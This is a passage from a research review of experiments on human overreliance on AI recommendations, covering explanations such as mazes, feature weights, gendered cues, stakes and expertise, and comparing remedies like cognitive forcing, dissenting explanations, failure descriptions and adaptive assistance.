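In the second study, another 170 people saw the path as written directions beside the maze ("left, up, right"), which are much harder to check. They accepted more errors than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who got no explanation. In the fourth study, 114 people solved large mazes and earned 1 cent for each right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer errors in the 50-cent half.

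The paper reports these differences as estimates from a statistical model, apparently in log-odds. If so, the last column shows what each change would do to someone who accepts half of the AI's errors:

| Change | Mazes | Estimated reduction (95% interval) | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted path | Small | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 46% |
| Adding a highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 29% |
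| Adding a highlighted path | Large | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 15% |
| Highlighting the path instead of describing it | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 16% |
| Highlighting the path instead of describing it | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 16% |
| Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Large | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 28% |

The payment result makes sense given how much people could earn by checking. In this study, the AI was wrong about a quarter of the mazes instead of a fifth, so someone who checked perfectly could earn at most 0.25 cents more per maze at the lower rate than by accepting every recommendation, and at most 12.5 cents more at the higher rate. Skipping the check at the lower rate is therefore hard to call irrational. The rational benchmark used earlier doesn't account for this because it assumes that using information takes no effort.

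In the third study, the researchers also tried to make the AI's errors impossible to miss by turning the highlighted path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people rarely follow an AI when they know it is wrong. This is evidence against strong automation bias, at least in mazes.

In the last study, 76 people could give up part of their pay for a maze in exchange for an explanation, and they valued the explanations that saved them the most work most highly. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions. These sums were small, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents in the medium mazes.

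Explanations are unusually useful in mazes, however, because a path to the exit proves that the answer is correct. Adding up a device's points proves only that the model's answer follows from its rule. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that many common explanations give only a rough idea of how a model works and don't show whether a prediction is right.

It is also hard to predict how much effort a task takes. The researchers expected the highlighted path to help in medium mazes, and when it did not clearly do so, they suggested that those mazes weren't hard enough. They explain earlier disappointing results similarly. They think that in the experiments by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, judging reviews was too easy for explanations to save any work, and the arguments for the law-school questions were too hard to follow. These explanations are plausible, but almost any result would fit them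 unless researchers measure the effort beforehand.

### Grounds for disagreeing

Someone who is willing to check still needs a reason to reject the recommendation. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people find such reasons by asking 26 participants to think aloud. Half judged from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed a person's occupation from a biography. Each participant first decided 16 cases alone, then revisited them with an AI that was right on ten of them.

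For half the cases, the AI's prediction came with feature weights, shown as bars beside the profile or as coloured words in the biography. For the other half, it came with the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, along with the AI's prediction and the right answer for each.

People drew on three kinds of intuition, and each gave them a way to override the AI:

- **Intuition about the outcome.** They already had a firm answer that differed from the AI's. One participant ignored the prediction for a truck driver because they believed that drivers who haul private goods earn a lot.
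- **Intuition about the features.** They found something wrong with the AI's reasons. One participant noticed that the AI had picked up the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct".
- **Intuition about the AI's limits.** They saw a sign that this particular prediction was unreliable, such as errors on similar cases.

When shown examples, participants decided correctly 71% of the time in both tasks, compared with about 60% when they decided alone and 62.5% for the AI. When shown feature weights, they were right 61% of the time about income and 64% about occupations, not significantly better than when they decided alone. The feature weights improved decisions when the AI was right but worsened them when the AI was wrong.

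The paper's counts of individual decisions show where the advantage of examples came from. These are the cases in which the AI was wrong:

| What participants saw | Cases | Right alone | Right with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | 78 | 31 | 16 |
| Two examples, both of which the AI got wrong | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| Two examples, at least one of which the AI got right | 55 | 23 | 14 |

When the AI had been wrong about both similar people, participants nearly always rejected its prediction. They were right to, because the AI had never been wrong about both in the 130 cases where its prediction was correct. Without this warning, examples did little better than feature weights, with the share of right answers falling by 16 percentage points rather than 19. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from showing where the AI makes mistakes, and less from explaining its reasoning.

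Chen and colleagues also noticed that feature weights interfered with people's own judgment. The highlighted words drew participants' attention before they had read the biography, and one participant complained that the highlights made them "think less". When shown examples instead, people could look at the case first. Feature weights also required people to judge exact quantities. People may have a view on whether age affects income, but few know how much weight it should get. Some participants rejected correct predictions because they disagreed with a single weight. Others thought the highlighted words were meaningless but followed incorrect predictions anyway.

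Lack of effort is a poor explanation for these participants' deference, because they were talking through their decisions and so can't have simply skipped the explanations. In five of the eight cases where they gave up a correct answer about income after seeing feature weights, they said they had no strong view of their own and deferred to the AI.

The numbers are small, and the researchers call their statistical analysis exploratory. Most participants worked with machine learning, so they may have been more alert than most people to signs that a model is unreliable. Thinking aloud reveals only the reasons people can put into words. Even so, the results suggest a difficulty for readable models. A short rule is more like the feature weights than the examples, because it shows how the model decides but not where it has failed before.

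### Reacting to suspicious words

People may also override a model because something in its explanation looks wrong, even if that has little to do with whether the prediction is wrong. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested this by asking 600 people to decide whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers.

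The researchers trained two simple models on separate vocabularies. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "she", but also "dance" and "engineering". They picked 14 biographies for which both models made the same predictions. A third of the participants saw the job-related words highlighted, a third saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw no explanation. Everyone earned £0.05 for each correct answer.

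All six of the AI's errors followed stereotypes. It took three women professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors. Two of its correct predictions went against the stereotype, so that participants wouldn't think it sorted people by gender alone. The paper's percentages match the other 12 biographies, on which exactly half of the predictions were wrong:

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
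|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions overridden | 40.4% | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| Wrong predictions overridden | 50.0% | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| Right predictions overridden | 31.0% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| Right decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |

In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people who saw gendered words overrode the AI more often than people who saw job-related words, which Gallaga attributes to suspicion of gender bias. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw gendered words overrode only 1.4 percentage points more wrong predictions, but 4.6 points more correct ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups.

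The suspicion was reasonable, because this AI did make stereotyped mistakes. Seeing that it used the word "she" gave participants a reason to doubt that a woman was a teacher. But half of the women it labelled as teachers in the experiment were teachers, and "she" appeared in their biographies as well as in those of the women it mislabelled, so participants had to go back to the biography to tell them apart.

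Highlighting gendered words changed who was affected by the mistakes. Without explanations, people wrongly labelled women professors as teachers 41.3% of the time, but men professors only 21.9% of the time. With gendered words highlighted, the rates were 36.6% and 26.9%, which halved the gap. Highlighting job-related words widened it to 24.1 percentage points, as people became more willing to accept that a man was a professor. People also corrected fewer of the errors about male teachers, 33.0% compared with 41.1% without an explanation. Highlighting words that look relevant can therefore make people less likely to reject a wrong answer.

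After the task, participants rated how fair the AI's procedure was. Those who thought it unfair overrode more predictions, but were no better at choosing which ones to override. This seems relevant to readable models, which show every feature they use. A judge who sees that a rule uses a defendant's age might override it more often because it seems unfair, without being any better at spotting its errors.

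Participants who saw no explanations still left half of the model's wrong predictions uncorrected, so highlighted words made only a modest difference to how often people accepted errors. The experiment can't show why people accept a model's errors when they see no explanation.

### Letting the AI take responsibility

People may check an AI's recommendations less carefully if they feel that the AI, rather than they, will be to blame for a mistake. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. About half of them also saw a chart of the features behind it. The AI was very accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data until half of its recommendations were wrong.

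Participants then rated how transparent and how competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers used a statistical model to relate these ratings to how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one:

| Relationship | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Perceived transparency and trust in the AI's competence | 0.80 |
| Perceived transparency and responsibility given to the AI | 0.66 |
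| Trust and right answers given up | 0.27 |
| Responsibility given to the AI and right answers given up | 0.33 |
| Perceived transparency and right answers given up, with trust and responsibility held equal | −0.26 |

Among people who trust the AI equally and hold it equally responsible, those who find it more transparent give up fewer right answers (−0.26). But people who find it more transparent also tend to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both ratings are associated with giving up more right answers. These indirect links add up to 0.43 (0.80 × 0.27 + 0.66 × 0.33), so the overall relationship between perceived transparency and giving up right answers is 0.17. None of the three ratings was separately related to switching from a wrong answer to a right one.

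This does not establish that the charts themselves made people trust the AI more or shift responsibility to it. The researchers varied only whether people saw a chart, and charts had a fairly weak effect on perceived transparency (0.19). Seeing a chart correlated at just 0.10 with giving the AI responsibility, and about as weakly with trust and with giving up right answers. In a sample of 200, correlations this small could easily be due to chance.

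Participants also gave these ratings after making their decisions, so those who had followed the AI may have held it responsible because they had followed it. To test whether responsibility affects reliance, researchers would have to vary it directly, for example by telling half of the participants that they alone would be accountable for their decisions.

Most of the harm came from a minority of participants. On average, participants gave up one right answer over the 12 cars and corrected 0.6 wrong ones. More than half never gave up a right answer.

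### Raising the stakes

If people accept errors because checking isn't worth the trouble, they should accept fewer when more depends on the answer. The maze study with bonuses supports this, and in the studies with film questions, people consulted a mostly wrong AI a little less often when errors cost them money. But *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found the opposite.

Participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in imaginary creatures made of eight blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of a set of symptoms. After a tutorial, participants judged 40 X-ray images alone and then the same images with an AI that was right about 28 of them. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, and participants expected a bonus of up to £1.50. In the raised-stakes group, it was life-threatening, and they could earn £4.50 but would lose some of it if their accuracy fell below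 90%, and all of it below 75%. (Johnson paid everyone the full £4.50 in the end.)

With the AI's help, the 28 people in the raised-stakes group spent longer on each image than the 24 in the low-stakes group, but they accepted more of the AI's errors and were no more accurate overall. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the typical person in the raised-stakes group kept the right answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

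A participant who accepted every AI recommendation would have been right 70% of the time, which was too low to earn any bonus in the raised-stakes group. The AI was equally accurate on the practice images, so participants could have noticed how often it was wrong.

In the low-stakes group, people who took one standard deviation longer had roughly three times the odds of keeping a right answer when the AI disagreed. In the raised-stakes group, the estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1). These figures fit better with the simpler reading that thinking longer stopped helping than with Johnson's description, in which people increasingly deferred to wrong advice the longer they thought.

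Johnson suggests that the creatures were hard to judge, so participants under pressure became unsure of themselves and let the AI decide, perhaps also to share the responsibility. The maze results are compatible with this, since participants who looked longer at a highlighted path eventually found the wall, while looking longer at an X-ray might only have given people more reasons to doubt their own answer.

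However, the experiment was small and changed the bonus and the severity of the disease together. The two groups also rated the diagnosis about equally important, with a median of 5 out of 5 each, so it isn't clear how much higher the stakes felt to the raised-stakes group.

### Doctors and laypeople

People who know a subject well should find it easier to think of reasons to disagree with a recommendation. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with different levels of medical knowledge in two experiments, one with 623 laypeople and one with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the results in August 2026.

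In an experiment described by Digital Health Insights, participants diagnosed skin conditions from images. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a written explanation from a language model or images of similar conditions. Overall, the AI improved accuracy and reduced the differences in accuracy between skin tones.

The written explanations made laypeople more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, reports that the gain from correct advice was about 13%, the largest of any explanation type, and that the effect weakened sharply with clinical training but did not disappear. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes co-author Roxana Daneshjou as saying that people with the least medical knowledge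 are the most likely to be misled.

Medical knowledge, the most obvious explanation, is only one of the ways doctors differ from laypeople. Doctors are also used to being held accountable for their diagnoses, and judging a skin lesion takes them less effort. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) interprets the result as evidence that deference depends on the user and the task. A comparison between two such different groups can't support a more specific conclusion.

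Other experiments with doctors are less reassuring. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found both of these effects. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. Expertise helps people reject a recommendation only if they use it. In a study that Vasconcelos and colleagues cite, clinicians had no time to go through explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

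Experts also sometimes reject advice they should accept, as the allocators at Tapestry did, so a comparison of experts and laypeople has to count both kinds of mistake.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations fit the same results. If people accept fewer wrong recommendations when their pay goes up, they may be trying harder or feeling more responsible. An experiment can separate two explanations only if it changes something that should affect acceptance under one but not the other.

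| Explanations to separate | Where they differ | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Effort or a lack of grounds | If effort is the problem, higher pay should reduce overreliance. If people lack grounds, it should only make them take longer. | Higher pay helped in the mazes, where a check could prove the error. Higher stakes did not help with the X-rays. |
| A lack of grounds or misleading cues | Good grounds should lead people to override wrong predictions in particular. A misleading cue should lead them to override right ones too. | Gendered words led to more overrides of both kinds. Two failed examples led people to reject predictions that were in fact wrong. |
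| Effort or responsibility | If responsibility matters, changing who has to answer for the decision should change reliance even if pay and difficulty stay the same. | Matschak and colleagues measured responsibility but did not vary it. |

The contrast between the mazes and the X-rays suggests that effort and grounds for rejecting the AI's advice both matter, but the tasks differ in too many ways to confirm this. A better test would use Johnson's X-rays for all participants and mark the symptoms on half of the images, so that participants could quickly see when the AI was wrong about those. If both factors matter, higher stakes should reduce overreliance on the AI for the marked images but not for the others.

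Chen and colleagues' examples also do not completely rule out effort as an explanation. Some participants seemed to find the examples more demanding than the feature weights, which suggests that ease of use did not make the examples effective. But once participants had read them, they could see very quickly from two failed predictions that the AI was unreliable.

The apartment experiments provide the most relevant evidence on interpretable models. Laypeople knew enough to doubt the model's price for the unusual apartments, and the notice about the layout seemed to help them use that knowledge. Lack of knowledge therefore probably doesn't explain why they followed the model, but it is unclear whether information overload or something else kept them from using what they knew.

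The device task could distinguish the explanations more clearly. Participants who pass both the test on the true rule and the simulation test know enough to reject the model's answer for a serviced device. If they still accept it, the experimenter can vary the pay for some of them and the responsibility for others, without changing the model or its recommendations.

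## What reduces overreliance without making people reject good advice?

Each explanation for overreliance suggests a remedy. If people accept errors because checking takes effort, a designer can make them think before they see the recommendation. If they lack grounds for disagreeing, a designer can tell them where the model fails. But telling people that the model is useless could also lower overreliance, and they would then reject its good advice too.

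A good remedy therefore has to widen the gap between how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. In the car experiment from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the richest screen barely widened this gap because it raised both rates by similar amounts.

A wider gap between how often people accept right and wrong advice doesn't always make them more accurate. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time. If people accept wrong advice 12 percentage points less often and right advice 4 points less often, they correct three errors in every 100 cases but make three new ones. Acceptance of wrong advice therefore has to fall by three times as many points as acceptance of right advice to keep accuracy the same. For a model with accuracy *m*, the ratio is *m*/(1 − *m*), or nine to one if the model is 90% accurate. General suspicion is therefore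 more likely to do harm when the model is more accurate.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt quick judgments and make people reason before they continue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

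Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forcing functions in an online experiment. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with one that was lower in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They had about ten options for each choice. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

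The researchers tried three forcing designs:

- **Answer first.** Participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait.** A message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **On request.** Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

In two comparison designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Some participants worked without AI. Each of the 199 people in the analysis did two blocks of 12 scored meals, with a different design in each block and three AI errors per block. These are the results for picking the ingredient to remove:

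| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 16 points, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The paper doesn't give the acceptance rate for right advice. Estimated from its other figures, that rate fell from about 72% to about 67%. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice grew from about 8 points to about 19, so people probably did get better at telling them apart. Accuracy hardly changed because the model was right 75% of the time. Right advice was therefore three times as common as wrong advice, and the small drop in its acceptance roughly offset the benefit of rejecting more wrong advice. These estimates are rough because they rely on rounded averages from a statistical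 model.

Forcing also left much of the overreliance in place. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design did much worse than people who had no AI. Acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26% when the whole decision is counted, including the replacement ingredient, and that drop could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it is better to ask for an answer first or to make people wait.

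Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was significant. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do better the less they trusted and liked the system, so a designer who relies on user ratings may choose a version that leads people to accept more of the AI's errors.

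The researchers also asked how much participants enjoy demanding mental work, a trait called need for cognition. Among people who scored above the median, forcing reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that the benefits went mostly to people with a high need for cognition, and *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) repeats this conclusion.

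The evidence that cognitive forcing helps people with a high need for cognition more than others is thin. The researchers split participants by need for cognition and tested each half separately, but a significant result in only one half doesn't establish that the halves differ. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct ingredient choices from 8% to 29% in one half and from 9% to 26% in the other. People with a high need for cognition were also the ones who disliked the forcing designs.

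De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested another way of making people think in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. They left out part of the AI's explanation so that people would have to engage with it. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the effort account, because full explanations probably made the answers easier to check than partial ones did.

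Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people do writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental load. Asking both questions may not have helped, and may even have done harm. In a separate study where 12 people tried the different versions, participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, which again suggests that people's preferences are a poor guide to what reduces overreliance.

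Paying people for accuracy is a less direct way to make them think. In Study 2 by Marcoccia and colleagues, access to the mostly wrong AI lowered the share of right answers by 17.6 points when people weren't paid for accuracy and by 16.1 points when they were, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). Payment did make people less sure of themselves. The AI raised their confidence by 46 points out of 100 without payment and by 36 with it.

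### Showing an argument for the other answer

Explanations usually support only the model's own answer. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested the effect of also showing people a second model's argument for the opposite answer.

They used the task from Lai and Tan's experiment, in which people judge whether hotel reviews are real or fake. The main model was a linear one with an accuracy of 87%, and the second was a neural network with an accuracy of 79%. The two disagreed on about 10% of the reviews. The researchers took all 20 reviews for the experiment from this group, and the main model was wrong about eight of them. The 178 participants all saw the main model's prediction, in one of four versions:

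1. The prediction alone.
2. The prediction with the words that supported it highlighted.
3. The same as version 2, followed by the second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported that.
4. The prediction with the main model's evidence for both answers highlighted.

People who saw the second model's argument accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who saw only the supporting words (p < 0.001). They also accepted fewer than people who saw one model's evidence for both sides (p = 0.009), so having more to read can't fully explain the difference. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups.

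Reingold and colleagues conclude that dissent reduced overreliance without reducing accuracy. But if accuracy stayed the same, people must have rejected one more right prediction for every additional wrong one they rejected. The stable accuracy also doesn't show that they became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. If they had simply become 10 percentage points less likely to accept either kind, their accuracy would have fallen by only 2 points, too little to detect with about 45 people per group.

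A further group of 45 people judged the same reviews without AI and were right 61% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, people without AI scored 0.12 for agreement with the main model, and people who saw the supporting words scored 0.34. Those who also saw the dissenting argument agreed with the model about as much as people without AI did, and the two groups' answers differed significantly on only one of the 20 reviews. The dissenting argument seems to have largely cancelled the model's influence. This did no harm here because the model was right about only 60% of these reviews, but it would be harmful with a model that is much better than its users.

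In ordinary use the two models would agree on nine reviews out of ten, so people could treat a rare disagreement as a warning. The researchers also describe how to produce a disagreement on any review, for example by adding the review to the training data with the opposite label. With 320 training examples, this flipped the prediction for 91% of reviews, and the new model was still 84% accurate. But a model built to disagree will also disagree when the first model is right, so people could no longer treat disagreement as a warning and would have to judge the arguments.

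According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier research on chatbots found that explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers, while showing sources made people more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Expressing doubt with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" also made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, although the effect depended on the wording.

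### Telling people where the model fails

A designer who knows which kinds of cases an AI gets wrong can tell users. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested short statements about how well an AI does on a particular kind of case, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

The experiment used three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, about 25 people worked alone, about 25 had a simulated AI, and about 25 had the AI with descriptions. Everyone judged 30 cases. The AI was correct on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of the five in one weak group and one of the five in another. For reviews, the weak groups were very short texts and texts with more than three exclamation marks. The descriptions appeared only with the ten weak-group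 cases.

The results differed by task:

- **Reviews.** People with descriptions were more accurate than people without AI, but the gain came from the ordinary reviews. On the weak groups, the descriptions made no significant difference.
- **Satellite images.** Overall accuracy did not differ among the three groups. People working alone were already right about 90% of the time, so the AI had little to add.
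- **Birds.** The AI often confused red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers. People who saw only its predictions did worse on these birds than people without AI, and the descriptions removed this harm.

The woodpecker result is the most encouraging. People could tell the two birds apart but deferred to the AI until a description prompted them to look again, much like the red notice in the apartment experiment. The descriptions didn't help with two similar kinds of wren, perhaps because people couldn't correct the AI's answer even when they doubted it.

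The result for reviews is harder to explain. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who read that the AI was 20% accurate could have given the opposite answer and been right 80% of the time. A participant who did this for both weak groups and accepted the AI's answer elsewhere would have scored 87%. Even with descriptions, participants on average scored below the 73% they would have got by accepting every answer. They improved by about 0.6 points per review, so some may have needed time to learn how to use the information.

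Cabrera and colleagues argue that descriptions also made people rely more on the AI when no warning appeared. That would be valuable, since most remedies make people more suspicious of all advice. But people with descriptions were not significantly more accurate than people with the AI alone in any task, either on ordinary cases or overall. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a useful effect. Unlike the forcing designs, the descriptions did not appear to lower user ratings.

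*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tests a method for teaching people, before they start working with an AI, when to rely on it. An algorithm searches for groups of similar cases in which people have relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group, comparing it with other cases and refining the description over several rounds, and users learn the resulting rules. In experiments on object detection and question answering, the method could make people working with an AI more accurate.

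This approach targets people's mistakes as well as the AI's. People who already notice that an AI fails on blurred photographs don't need a rule about it, but they may need one about the kinds of cases where they wrongly distrust the AI. Higher accuracy alone can't show whether people accepted more correct advice or less incorrect advice.

Both methods would be easy to combine with a readable model. In the device task, an experimenter could note under the model's rule that the model is usually wrong when it calls a recently serviced device faulty. Participants would then know the error boundary without having to work it out.

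### Adapting to how much a person trusts the AI

The same person may trust an AI too much after a run of good advice and too little after a few mistakes. *Adjust for Trust* tests an AI that responds to these changes in trust. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms.

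Trust in the AI predicted whether people followed its advice when they disagreed with it. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The researchers therefore had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5 and, when trust was above 8, reasons its answer might be wrong. The supporting reasons reduced rejection of right advice by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and the opposing reasons reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23% when trust was high.

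This remedy helped people tell good advice from bad. The opposing reasons reduced the combined rate of the two errors, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, by as much as 36%. That is more than the largest drop in acceptance of wrong advice alone, so in at least one setting people must also have rejected less right advice. The opposing reasons appeared whether or not the AI was right, so people seem to have judged whether the reasons applied to the case.

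Both kinds of explanation helped less when they appeared with every problem, and supporting explanations shown every time made doctors less accurate. The researchers suspect that people who always saw explanations came across many misleading ones and stopped trusting them.

They also tested delays with the science questions. A ten-second pause after the recommendation reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a message that the AI was thinking, shown for ten seconds before the recommendation, did not help.

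In a final experiment, two groups of 30 people answered science questions with help from a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. Adapting the explanations to people's trust reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 56.4% to 42.4% when trust was high, and raised acceptance of correct advice from 34.9% to 55.6% when trust was low. These rates cover only cases in which people had first disagreed with the model.

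A weakness of these comparisons is that the explanations may themselves change trust. People whose trust is low despite helpful explanations may differ from people whose trust is low without them, so the people compared may not have been similar. The groups were also small, with 20 doctors in each.

The method would be difficult to use outside an experiment, because few workplaces reveal the right answer after every decision and few people would want to rate their trust each time. The researchers tried to infer trust from earlier decisions instead, but none of their five methods could reliably identify moments of high or low trust. A fixed threshold also doesn't account for whether the trust is deserved, since someone who rates their trust in an excellent AI at 9 may be right to do so.

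### Adapting to how often a person overrelies

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, adapted the assistance to people's behaviour instead. Participants played doctors treating aliens during a 20-minute shift. For each alien, they solved a logic puzzle, combining the symptoms with written treatment rules to find the best medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

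The researchers included a few puzzles with a deliberately wrong recommendation to see who would follow it. In the first experiment, with 147 people, the answers to two easy puzzles of this kind predicted with 92% accuracy whether someone was in the more overreliant half. Adding personality traits and response times did not improve the prediction.

In the second experiment, with 526 people, the assistance changed after two such puzzles. If it matched the person, overreliant participants saw recommendations only when the AI was certain, while the others saw every recommendation, usually before they answered. The table gives people's average accuracy in points above or below the AI's own:

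| Assistance | Overreliant people | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the person | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Matched to the opposite type | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Recommendation always shown first | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random mix, including no AI | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Matched assistance helped overreliant people significantly, but made no significant difference to the others or to the overall average.

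The gain for overreliant people also depended on the researchers treating the AI as uncertain whenever its recommendation was wrong. This is unrealistic, because real models are sometimes confident when they are wrong. In the experiment, hiding uncertain advice hid all the wrong advice. The results show that people do better without bad recommendations, but not that they learned to reject them.

The results also don't show that personalization was necessary. When the other participants got the assistance meant for the opposite type, they received the same filtered advice and scored 8 points above the AI, compared with 5 points above it with the version meant for them. They also took 40 seconds per puzzle instead of 51. Hiding uncertain advice from everyone might therefore have worked at least as well as personalizing the assistance.

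People who were not overreliant at first accepted 41% of wrong recommendations with matched assistance, compared with 18% among similar people who had a random mix of assistance. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the mix taught people to check the AI's answer, and that those with matched assistance switched to it after about six minutes, too early to learn this. In the first experiment, where everyone had ten minutes of mixed assistance, people who were not overreliant then accepted only 22% of wrong recommendations. This analysis was exploratory, but practice without constant advice may help people keep checking.

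### The remedies compared

The figures below are not directly comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty and the researchers counted different decisions. The figures for trust-adapted explanations come from the experiment with a real language model.

| Remedy | Task | Sample | Acceptance of wrong advice | Acceptance of right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting or asking for advice | Replacing ingredients | 199 | 64% → 48% | About 72% → 67% (estimated) |
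| Argument from a dissenting model | Spotting fake reviews | 178 | Fell | Probably fell, since accuracy did not change significantly |
| Descriptions of where the AI fails | Reviews, satellite images, birds | 225 | Apparently fell for woodpeckers, no clear change elsewhere | No clear change |
| Explanations adapted to trust | Science questions | 60 | 56% → 42% when trust was high | 35% → 56% when trust was low |
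| Assistance adapted to overreliance | Treating aliens | 526 | Overreliant people no longer saw wrong advice; 41% among others, compared with 18% for a random mix | Not reported |
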